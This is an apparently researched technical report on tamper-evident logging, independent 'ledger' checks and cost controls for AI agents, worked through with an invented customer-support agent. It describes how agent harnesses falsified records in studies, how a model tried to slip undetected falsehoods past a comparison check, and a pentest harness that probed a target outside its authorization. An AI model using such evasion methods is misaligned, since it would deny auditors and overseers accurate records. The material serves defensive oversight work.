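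The remaining hash can reveal personal data. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer with a good graphics card can hash them all in minutes to find a match. The gateway should add a long random value to the details before hashing them, store it with the details and delete both together. The anchor should contain no personal data, since the operator may be unable to delete it.

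Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. Compliance also depends on what the remaining entries reveal. For routine deletion of old entries, Crosby and Wallach describe a tree that lets the log keeper prove it removed only those covered by an agreed rule.

### What the log costs

Hashing adds little overhead to logging. On a single desktop-class machine, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event with all layers switched on, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and signed an anchor. At 512 bytes per entry, the invented agent's log grows by about 12 megabytes a day.

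Saving entries reliably takes longer. Zhang measured 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, most of it spent on storage. A single writing process handled about 400 actions a second, while the hypothetical agent's loop would produce at most about 10 entries a second. Building a proof was slower, taking 19 milliseconds for a log of 10,000 entries, because Zhang's implementation loaded every hash each time.

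A central log for many agents can still become a bottleneck. In a test with 314 machines, NovaFabric's upload service lost no records but never handled more than 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces this to worker processes that each handled requests one at a time. A gateway that waits for such a service before every write would slow the agent down far more than the hashing does, so it should save entries locally first and copy them to the central log later.

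### When logging fails

If the gateway can't save the intent, it should refuse the write. Otherwise, the agent could change customer records with no evidence of what it did. If the log fails after a write has gone through, the gateway should stop accepting writes until the log works again and someone has checked the entries without outcomes. It should also pause the holding periods of pending writes, or it will apply those writes when it can't record the results.

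A failed anchor is less urgent because the entries still exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system lets the agent continue while the number of exposed entries grows. Schneier and Kelsey leave the decision to the operator. In their design, a high-security system may wait for the trusted machine's confirmation before doing anything, while other systems may continue without it.

The invented agent could reasonably continue for up to 15 minutes after the last successful anchor and then stop. That exposes at most 190 entries, at one entry per write, and keeps a brief outage of an outside service from interrupting customer support. Deletions and refunds should never take effect before the gateway has anchored their intents. With a 20-minute hold, this requirement adds no delay unless anchoring has failed.

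### What the EU AI Act requires

Three provisions of the EU AI Act deal with logs, all for high-risk AI systems only. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system.

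The EU has postponed the high-risk rules beyond August 2, 2026, the date Zhang gives for when they become enforceable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law. An agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness would count as high-risk, but one that only updates contact details probably would not.

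None of the three provisions requires tamper evidence. Seyedkazemi Ardebili goes further than the text in arguing that regulation now presumes records that an independent party can check. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 requires automatic recording but does not prescribe cryptographic protection. A log without hashes could therefore meet the logging duties, although its operator would find it harder to convince a regulator that nobody had edited it.

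## What a log that passes its check proves

When a hash-chained log passes its check, this proves only that the entries match the stored hashes. An operator who has to convince a regulator will probably cite the pass, and people often take it to prove much more than it does. Most of the claims they make for such logs need evidence from outside the log.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed an entry | A key that the editor didn't have, or an anchor from before the change |
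| Nobody removed an entry from the middle | The same, plus an explanation for entries deleted under a retention rule |
| Nobody cut off the end | The latest hash and entry count, from someone outside |
| Nobody rewrote the whole log | Earlier anchors, from someone the operator doesn't control |
| Everyone sees the same log | A comparison of the hashes that different readers received |
| An entry existed by a given time | A dated anchor that covers the entry |
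| The log is complete | A separate record that every relevant action must reach |
| The entries are true | Separate evidence of what each action did |

### Routine deletions

A missing entry doesn't always mean tampering. Operators delete old entries when a retention period ends, and the first surviving entry then refers to a hash that is no longer in the log. The system described in *KYA* (2026), which records evidence about agents, reports such a gap as a "clean cut". This avoids false alarms, but someone could also hide the first week of a log by passing the deletion off as routine. An auditor therefore has to compare the cut with the written retention rule.

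The same system keeps a separate chain for each agent run, so many runs can log at once without waiting for each other. But someone could delete one run's entire chain and leave every other chain intact. An operator who uses this layout should therefore also keep an anchored list of runs.

### Why a shortened log passes

Suppose the invented agent's log has 5,000 entries when the loop starts at 14:00. By 14:15 it has 190 more, one per write. If someone then deletes those 190, the remaining hashes are all still correct, because none depends on a later entry.

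The shortened log is identical to the genuine log as it stood at 14:00, so a check that rejected it now would also have rejected the genuine log then. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) states the general rule for the log of its screening system for AI-planned genome edits: any opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

Only information from outside the log can show whether it was shortened or was always short. If an anchor from 14:15 gives a count of 5,190 and the log has 5,000 entries, 190 are missing. The anchor needs the hash as well as the count, because otherwise someone could replace the missing entries with 190 harmless ones and the count would still match. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) uses a chain with a secret key and still relies on a saved checkpoint of the hash and length to detect a shortened log.

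### Who holds the anchor

In the current release of BioFirewall, the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it. Ali and colleagues conclude that the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator. Their software can compare the log with an outside hash and count, but the operator has to find someone to keep them.

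An outside holder of the log can also be a party to the dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud. Its protection relies on trusting Amazon, so it doesn't help a company in a dispute with Amazon.

An operator can also keep two versions of a log and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose both versions share their first 5,000 entries, but entry 5,001 is a $500 refund in one and a $50 refund in the other. The customer gets one version and the regulator gets the other, and both pass the check. The two readers can detect this by comparing their hashes at entry 5,001, since a single log can have only one hash there.

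A time stamp alone doesn't prevent a split view, because an ordinary time-stamping service stamps any hash it receives, so the operator could have both versions stamped. A public list of anchors is better because every reader can see whether the operator has submitted two hashes for the same count.

Time stamps from an outside service help to date entries, because the time written inside an entry comes from the gateway's own clock, which the operator can change. An outside anchor at 14:05 shows that the entries it covers existed by then. If the gateway also copies the service's signed reply into its next entry, that entry and all later ones must have been written after the reply, since nobody could have predicted it. With an anchor every 5 minutes, an auditor can then date each entry to within about 5 minutes.

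### Two tests of a hash chain

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tested a chained log of human decisions about agents that had halted. Each entry had a message authentication code. The test tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each. It changed a field, deleted a middle entry, swapped the first two entries, or replaced a code with random characters. The fifth method forged the first entry's code and copied the forgery into the second entry, so that the link between them looked correct. The check detected all 500 alterations.

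The attacker in this test didn't have the key needed to rebuild the log, and none of the five methods cut off the log's end. The 500 trials are also closer to five results than to 500, because a check of this kind catches a given method for the same reason every time. The test is good evidence that the software detects edits by attackers without the key.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the program that writes the record is at fault. They added a hash chain to the record of Aider, a coding agent, and made its harness falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

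| | Fernandez | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the alteration | Someone without the key | The harness that writes the record |
| Time of the alteration | After logging | During logging |
| Alterations the chain revealed | 500 of 500 | 0 of 28 |

These results are consistent, because a chain shows whether entries have changed since the logger hashed them, and Aider's harness hashed text that was already false. If the invented agent's gateway paid a $500 refund and logged $50, correcting that entry later would make the log fail its check.

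A log can also record a bad decision accurately. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) tested a harness for agents that attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. When the main target lay outside the client's authorization, the harness examined it anyway and logged the start of the work as allowed. The log's chain was intact, with the mistake recorded in it.

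### What existing agents record

Most agent records don't even have a chain. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three had an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and one of those also computed a checksum over its log. The other thirteen had nothing of the kind. Claude Code wasn't in the sample because its source code isn't public.

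Language models did this examination and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the remaining one. Human reviewers didn't check this question, but on others in the same examination they agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, just short of the researchers' 80% minimum. The finding of zero seems reliable, since neither model found an exception, but the split between thirteen and three is less certain.

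Records can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per model reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also omits the exchange when it rejects a call because of one of its arguments. For these reasons, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

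The harness didn't run the rejected calls, so these gaps hide requests but not changes. A hidden request can still matter, for example if the model tried to delete a database and the harness happened to reject the call. Such gaps were much rarer elsewhere. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

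### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five agent harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, some based on real production failures and others from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. They then gave the records to three language models and to human volunteers. The readers were good at naming the fault the agent had worked on, but much worse at noticing when someone had altered a record.

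| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest false-alarm rate, 5%, but missed half of the alterations. Gemini detected more but also flagged two in five clean records. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when tampering is rare. If one record in a hundred has been altered, only about one in eleven of Sonnet's flags would be correct.

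These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier tampering would be easier to notice. Dai and colleagues revised their alteration script five times, until a model that saw both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

The readers were no better at detecting omissions in the Aider runs. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented sentences were easier to detect, and Sonnet flagged all 14 when asked about faithfulness. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

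The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. Sonnet marked 87% of its quotations this way, while a mechanical check found 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An operator who uses a model to review logs therefore shouldn't assume that evidence is independent because the model marked it so.

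### A second writer

A second writer is a process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same run. Dai and colleagues split theirs between the two points a harness can't avoid. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. They call this record the ledger.

A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. If a message appears only in the ledger, the harness has left it out, and if text appears only in the record, someone has added or changed it. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into comparable pieces. It also needs a short list of exemptions for text that the harness may legitimately add, such as an error message.

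The comparison caught all 28 falsehoods in the Aider runs, but the researchers had planted those themselves. Their most convincing test used GPT-5.5 with three harnesses, and they set every rule before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It correctly reported that 15 of the clean records were missing tool calls, which SWE-agent had left out.

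Another test used records from runs with DeepSeek, for which nobody had written the splitting rules. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms arose because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the record contained text that the ledger's model traffic lacked. After the researchers widened the exemptions, the comparison flagged only one clean record. They had already seen the records, so that figure is weak evidence of how the comparison would perform on new ones.

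Finding no false alarms in 84 records also leaves the true rate somewhat uncertain. If the rate were 3%, a sample of that size would still contain no false alarms about 8% of the time. At that rate, the operator of the hypothetical agent, which runs 288 tasks a day, would have to investigate about nine false alarms daily.

Giving a reader the ledger doesn't replace comparing the records by script. In the main set of runs, having the ledger changed how often the models correctly named the fault by at most two percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether the ledger helped the models notice alterations.

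### What the second writer can miss

To test whether an adversarial harness could fool the comparison, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetected falsehood to each record. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. But the model also tried repeating a genuine sentence in the wrong place, and all 35 of those attempts passed. A stricter version of the comparison, in which each ledger message can account for only one piece of the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, while the original had flagged none.

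A harness can also deceive both the model and the reader. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failing software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. Eleven of these runs had a failing result to change. The part of the ledger that monitored programs detected the change in all 11, because it had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. It reported no such change in 14 runs without tampering.

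The exit code doesn't include the text of the output, so the comparison doesn't detect changes a harness makes to the final output unless they affect success or failure. This happened once in the GPT-5.5 runs. The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes, because there is no separate source to compare them with.

The second writer must be out of the harness's reach. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no direct outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An operator who controls the ledger could still rewrite it. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found that they matched the ledger byte for byte. Such copies can verify what the model received and sent, but not which programs ran.

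The evidence comes from five harnesses, one operator and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. Longer runs and business tools could produce legitimate differences that these rules don't cover. The ledger is at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, and was 2.78 times their size in the form stored for the study.

### Why a seal cannot show that nothing is missing

A stronger seal wouldn't close this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this under a simple model of an audit. In this model, the audited party writes and signs its own log, and it may leave out actions but never invents them. Separate parties, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't change their records.

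Suppose an operator says that a person approved every refund the invented agent issued in March. Consider two possible histories:

1. The agent issued two refunds, both with approval. The log contains both.
2. The agent issued the same two refunds and a third without approval. The operator left the third out of the log.

The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes, signatures and anchors, because they depend only on the written entries. An auditor with no other evidence must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there were three refunds, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two, so the only safe verdict is that the records are insufficient to decide the question.

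Such a claim is much easier to disprove than to support. One refund without an approval disproves it, if the approval log is complete for that period. If part of the log is lost, the missing approval may have been in the lost part, so Zhao would report the case as undecidable and the loss as a separate failing.

Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's signed log passes its check and contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent could have sent the fourth email by another route, its log could have dropped the entry, or a person could have sent the email from the same account. The mismatch needs investigation, but it doesn't show who sent the email. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

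Evidence of approval also needs a separate source. In the same case, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for it. The audited party controls the software that logged the confirmation, so the log entry can't prove that a person approved the email's recipient and attachment. Even an approval from an independent server doesn't prove that the person understood what they were approving.

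Zhao assumes that the audited party never invents entries, but the harness in Hearsay did so when instructed. Auditors therefore have to compare records in both directions, as Zhao also recommends. The proof covers what an audit needs, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real deployment.

### What a gateway that no action can bypass adds

If every refund must pass through a gateway that the audited party doesn't control, and the gateway records each one, the third refund appears in the gateway's log even if the harness leaves it out. The two histories then produce different records, so an auditor can tell them apart.

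This works only if the gateway's log covers the whole period and records both the details the claim depends on, such as the amount and the customer, and the effects of the agent's requests. Kodathala's gateway normally leaves the harness to carry out the action, so its log gives a separate account of what the agent asked for but not of what happened. The invented agent's gateway applies each write itself, so its log can give a separate account of both.

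The gateway's log can't prove that every action went through the gateway. An auditor has to establish that by checking passwords and network rules and by trying to bypass the gateway. Comparing the log with the database's own list of changes also helps. Suppose the database lists 9,412 changes by the agent's account in one day and the gateway's log has 9,410 applied writes. The two extra changes may have happened just before a crash, in which case the log should contain two intents without outcomes. If it doesn't, another program may have used the agent's password, or the gateway may have failed to log the changes.

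When the same company runs the gateway, the database and the agent, a dishonest administrator could alter all three sets of records. For refunds, it is better to compare the log with the payment processor's statement, which the company can't edit. For a phone number, the customer may be the only outside source. The auditor's conclusion then depends on trusting at least one person inside the company, and the audit report should name that person's role.

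### A checklist for an auditor

1. Write down the claim before reading any records. Specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed, and what would count as support or contradiction. "The agent is safe" is too vague to audit.
2. List who writes each record, who can change it and who holds the keys. Treat two records under the same administrator's control as one source if that administrator is under suspicion.
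3. Get the anchors directly from whoever holds them. Recompute the chain, then compare its hashes and entry counts with every anchor, including the latest.
4. Look for late or missing anchors. Work out how many entries someone could have changed in each gap.
5. Ask other readers for the hash they received at the same entry count. Different hashes mean that the operator has shown people different logs.
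6. Compare deleted entries with the retention rule. If each run has its own chain, check for missing runs as well.
7. Test the checking software on a copy of the log. dos Santos lists useful cases, which include altering, removing and reordering entries, substituting evidence, cutting off the end and rebuilding the entire chain. dos Santos expects software to detect a complete rebuild only if it uses outside anchors.
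8. Compare the log with a record from another writer, in both directions. For the invented agent, match every database change to an applied write and every applied write to a database change. Fix the exemptions before running the comparison, and report how many mismatches each one removes.
9. Look for ways around the gateway. Check which accounts can change the database, and try to make a harmless change without the gateway.
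10. Check approvals in the system that issued them. Make sure each one covers the amount and recipient of the actual action.
11. Check a random sample of entries against evidence outside the company, for instance by calling customers. If 1% of entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.
12. Where the records can't settle the claim, say so and name the missing record. Don't report a violation just because a log is lost, and don't report compliance just because the chain passed its check.

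## How the controls fail when an agent runs away

An accounting agent made more than 15,000 paid calls to online services in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* attributes the case to a 2026 report by the security company Mandiant.

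Churchill (2026) retells the case for the consultancy Workloft in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and describes how the loop started. The agent was correcting discrepancies in a financial-services company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. The formatting tool it called for that record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record.

The figures work out to about $3.33 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. A token bucket like the invented agent's allows at most 640 calls in an hour, which would have cost about $2,100. A $500 budget would have ended the run after about 150 calls, probably within a minute.

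### How a loop forms

A loop like this needs only a failed tool, a retry and no stopping rule.

1. A tool fails, and the harness adds the error message to the model's input.
2. The model is still trying to finish the task, so it requests the same call again or a slight variation.
3. The harness runs the call because nothing counts the attempts. It would stop if the model gave a final answer, but the model doesn't have one yet.
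4. The tool fails again for the same reason, and the cycle repeats with a longer input.

The cycle ends after a few rounds if the fault is temporary, such as a busy server, but retrying won't fix a corrupted record, so the cycle continues. Retry code can form the same loop without the model, and when several layers each retry, the number of attempts multiplies.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, a feedback path that keeps triggering costly actions without an effective limit. In its code example, a function calls the model, runs the web search the model requests, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model stops requesting searches. A wrapper that appears to check a usage limit is outside the loop, so it would run only once no matter how many searches follow.

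*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, drawn from public bug reports on 21 open-source projects. It also includes 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature, for a total of 110 entries. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27, but the grouping is only a rough guide because two people who sorted the entries separately agreed moderately.

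Khan built the catalogue by searching for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so it shows that these failures recur across independent projects but not how common they are. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Developers often fixed the fault within days, but Khan found no case where anyone stopped the overrun before it cost a user money.

### A loop slower than the limit

A rate limit has no effect on an agent that repeats itself slowly. Suppose the invented agent saves a customer's address, misreads the reply as a failure and tries again every 10 seconds. It makes 6 writes a minute, or 8,640 a day, which is below its normal average of 8 a minute. The bucket refills at 10 a minute, so it stays almost full and the alarm for an empty bucket never goes off.

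A normal task takes 20 seconds, so one that is still running after 10 minutes needs attention, as does one that changes the same address a seventh time. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends monitoring the sequence of tool calls and sudden jumps in token use. This loop would show up in the sequence, but its token use would probably rise too gradually to count as a jump.

### Calls that get more expensive

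Token use rises because the harness usually resends the whole conversation with every call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the first input has P tokens and each call adds T more, N calls process N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2 input tokens. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, 10 calls process 65,000 tokens and 100 calls process 5.15 million, about 79 times as many.

OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, calls the wider problem "unbounded consumption". Its 2026 list for applications built on language models ranks the problem sixth, up from tenth. SC Media quotes an OWASP example in which a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100, yet no single request triggers a rate limit. If the cost rises evenly, the 100 turns cost about $25 in total, half of it in the last 30 turns. An operator can spot this by plotting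 the cost per call, which climbs even when the call rate stays the same.

Shortening the conversation lowers cost, but deleting old tool results can prevent the agent from finishing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and summarizing old results, using models from two providers. In one set of 12 tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarizing. In another set, where later steps depended on earlier results, agents finished 2 of 12 tasks when the harness deleted old results. When it kept short summaries instead, they finished 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

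### Fifty sub-agents

Some agents divide a task among sub-agents, which are copies of the model that each run their own loop. If each sub-agent has its own bucket, the total limit is multiplied by the number of sub-agents, just as it is with copies of the whole agent. Fifty sub-agents stuck in the invented agent's fast loop would get 50 × 190 = 9,500 writes through in 15 minutes, instead of 190. The operator therefore has to watch the number of running agents and the total writes per task.

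The remedy is to count every sub-agent's writes against the bucket and budget of the task that started it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that arranges agents in a tree and uses it to track their resource use. A sub-agent's ceiling cannot exceed the one the operator sets for the task.

A cap on depth alone is weak. If each agent may start seven sub-agents, a depth limit of two still allows 57 agents in total. Capping the total number of agents per task is simpler.

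### Writes left over after a stop

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its writes. In 15 minutes, the invented agent's loop can send 4,500 writes, of which the bucket lets 190 through. If the gateway queues the rest without a limit, 4,310 are still waiting when the person presses the button. At 10 a minute, they would keep reaching the database for another 7 hours and 11 minutes. The sign of this failure is that the customer database keeps changing under the agent's name when no agent is running.

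A queue that holds at most 50 writes, and that the gateway discards when it stops the agent, avoids most of this. But writes may also be waiting in the harness or in a job scheduler. Stopping the agent should also cancel the run's permission at the gateway, so that any write arriving later from that run fails.

A restart can also trigger old writes, because many programs resume unfinished work after a crash. Agent libOS, like Cordon, doesn't blindly resend an action when it can't determine the result. It may request a receipt from the outside service if that service supports this.

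### Refusals that flood the log

If the gateway refuses the excess writes instead of queuing them, the loop produces 4,310 refusals in the same 15 minutes. The log gets one entry for each refusal and two for each of the 190 successful writes, so about 92% of the new entries are refusals. The refusals take up only about 2 megabytes, but they make the real changes harder to find.

Looping sub-agents can also slow down the log. Fifty of them would add about 250 refusals a second, more than half of the roughly 400 actions a second that a single logging process handled in *Right to History*. If the log can't keep up, the gateway has to stop accepting writes, including those from other agents that share the log.

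The gateway can log the first refusal in full and then add one entry a minute with the number of identical refusals since. A refused write with a different tool or customer should still get its own entry, because it may be the one an investigator needs.

Someone also has to notice when a rate limit refuses requests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lost $600,000 worth of free credits in three weeks to attackers who had stolen a key, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR couldn't set a spending limit on its keys at the time, its dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users, and staff were used to heavy token use and odd errors. A runaway agent could have gone unnoticed for the same reasons.

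### A budget for each task

A budget caps an agent's total use, however slow, but a daily budget can be too loose to stop a slow loop. The invented agent makes up to 11,520 legitimate writes a day, so its daily budget has to be at least that high, and the slow loop's 8,640 writes would fit within it.

A budget for each task works much better. The largest legitimate task in the earlier examples needs 60 writes. With a budget of 60, the slow loop stops after 10 minutes, and the fast loop that waits for replies stops after about 2 minutes. A daily budget is still useful in case a fault keeps creating new tasks.

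The agent must not be able to get a new budget by starting a new task, so the system that assigns the work should issue the task identifiers. Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule in their Bounded Autonomy gateway, which gives each step of a task a single token budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming the step doesn't renew the budget.

The gateway should count each write against the budget when it accepts the write. If it counted only applied writes, a 20-minute hold would keep the count at zero for 20 minutes, and the bucket could let 240 writes into the hold in that time.

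### Charging after a call or reserving before it

Budgets in dollars have a similar problem, because the exact price of a model call is known only after the call ends. Suppose an agent has spent $9.90 of a $10 budget and makes 20 calls at once that turn out to cost $0.50 each. If the gateway charges for calls afterwards, it lets all 20 through because $0.10 is left, and the total reaches $19.90. If it reserves the maximum cost of each call beforehand, as the Bounded Autonomy gateway does, it refuses all 20.

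Khan tested five controls and his own software on a looping agent with a budget of $0.02. Three of the controls capped the number of steps or turns, and two tracked spending but charged for each call afterwards. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan's software reserved the cost of each call beforehand and never exceeded the budget.

The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan used the model's least random setting, so they count for little more than one result. Better evidence comes from 160 runs with varied settings, where reservation never exceeded the budget or wrongly refused a call. A four-line counter that reserved costs the same way did just as well with a single agent.

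When several sub-agents share a budget, checking the budget and reserving the money must be a single operation. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, and each made a call that cost 23. Without a lock on the budget, all three checked it before any had recorded a cost, and they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock, they never exceeded 60, but only one of the three calls went through, because each had to reserve 31 units. When Khan instead gave each sub-agent 20 of the 60 units in advance, none of the calls could run. With 100 units, all three ran.

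Reservation therefore leaves some affordable work undone. Khan's default estimate reserves about four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05, the system completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The remaining money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but it was less than the reservation for one. A more exact method reserves close to the actual cost, but it adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

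The method also depends on knowing the most a call can cost. Some models produce hidden reasoning that the provider charges for but the usual output limit doesn't cover. Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning limits as the main control for these models. Chen and colleagues end the run if a call exceeds its reservation.

### Step limits and progress

A cap on the number of steps is easy to add but hard to set, because a few legitimate requests need far more tool calls than the rest, as the TraceLab sessions showed. A step cap also doesn't reliably limit spending, which exceeded the dollar budget by up to 1,395% in one of Khan's tests.

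Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed cap of five consecutive tool-calling turns on 60 legitimate workflows that needed 8 to 12 steps. The cap cut off all 60 at turn 6. A revised cap that also depended on how fast the stored conversation was growing interrupted none, but they had used the same workflows to design it.

A budget can also increase as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues started an agent with $0.10 and raised the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 as it reached milestones. A separate program verified each milestone, so the agent couldn't get more money just by claiming success. With this budget, the agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10. The average cost per task rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

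Part of the improvement may come from the extra money, since the comparison didn't include a fixed cap of $0.16. The main advantage of the progress budget is that an agent stuck at the first milestone never gets more than $0.10. For the invented agent, the gateway could allow 40 writes at first and another 20 only if the first 40 had changed the records listed in the task.

### Detecting repeated calls

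A gateway can also detect a loop before the budget runs out. The gateway in Bounded Autonomy compares recent calls, their results and the changes they made. It checks for identical calls, repeated errors of the same kind and long stretches without progress.

A simple version computes a hash of the tool's name and arguments, excluding values that change with every call, such as a timestamp. If the same hash appears three times among a task's writes, the gateway stops the run. Reads need a higher threshold, because an agent may have good reason to check a delivery's status every minute.

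Exact matching misses an agent that tries something slightly different each time. The accounting agent may have done this, since it was looking for a correction that worked. The gateway should also count errors of the same kind on the same record, whatever the arguments were.

### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops the whole run when one of these checks finds a problem. For the invented agent, the triggers could be a 61st write, a third identical write, a fifth similar error on one record or a task that lasts longer than 15 minutes. The breaker should also stop the run if the agent runs out of money or reaches the earlier limits on refusals and empty buckets.

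The breaker has to block model calls as well as writes. Otherwise, the agent keeps running up a bill even though it can't change any more records. The breaker should also cover all sub-agents, discard the queue, pause the holding periods and call a person. Model calls already in progress may still cost money. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a $0.10 limit that counted the cost of each call afterwards let spending reach $0.105.

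SC Media describes a simulation in which the security vendor Forcepoint demonstrated a circuit breaker. A research agent read a source that kept suggesting more topics. Without limits on calls or depth, it made 500 calls for $10. With both limits and a circuit breaker, it made one call for $0.02. The simulation used an imitation tool, and Forcepoint chose the price and the ceiling of 500 calls. Forcepoint hadn't seen a real case of this kind, and the result doesn't show whether the protected agent could still do useful research.

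The tests of Bounded Autonomy give a better idea of what stopping costs. Chen and colleagues simulated attacks that inflated tool results or returned false timeouts, but a faulty tool could do the same. These are their results with one model at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Problem | Tokens saved | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Very large tool result | 76.9% | 3 percentage points lower |
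| Large results that stay in the conversation | 22.5% | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| Repeated timeouts | 5.1% | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The test injected at most four timeouts per task, so the small saving on timeouts is weak evidence about a severe runaway. On harmless tasks, the controls left the completion rate unchanged at 76% with this model and raised it from 83% to 86% with another.

A system can save much of the lost work if it is allowed to retry within strict limits. Chen and colleagues set aside part of each run's token budget for recovery, which can't be refilled. Before retrying, the system checks which actions have already succeeded so that it doesn't repeat them. Under repeated timeouts, agents completed 55% of tasks with recovery and 31% without it.

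### Tests before deployment

The operator should test these controls on a copy of the customer database, with imitation email and payment services. A script should replace the model so that each loop is repeatable. The expected results below assume a bucket of 40 permits that refills at 10 a minute, a queue of 50, a budget of 60 writes per task and a 20-minute hold. Each test starts with a full bucket, and the loops write to different customers except where noted in the table.

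| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send 5 writes a second without waiting for replies | The gateway stops the run after 12 seconds. It discards 18 queued writes and pauses 42 held ones. |
| Send writes as fast as replies allow, up to 5 a second | The alarm goes off after just over a minute, and the gateway stops the run after about 2 minutes with 60 writes. |
| Send 6 writes a minute | Nothing waits for a permit. The gateway stops the run at the 61st write, after 10 minutes. |
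| Send the same write repeatedly, with a new idempotency key each time | The gateway stops the run at the third write. |
| Start 50 looping sub-agents | The gateway accepts no more than 60 writes from all of them together. |
| Stop a run with writes waiting, then restart the gateway and the harness | No further writes from that run reach the database, and the log accounts for each one. |
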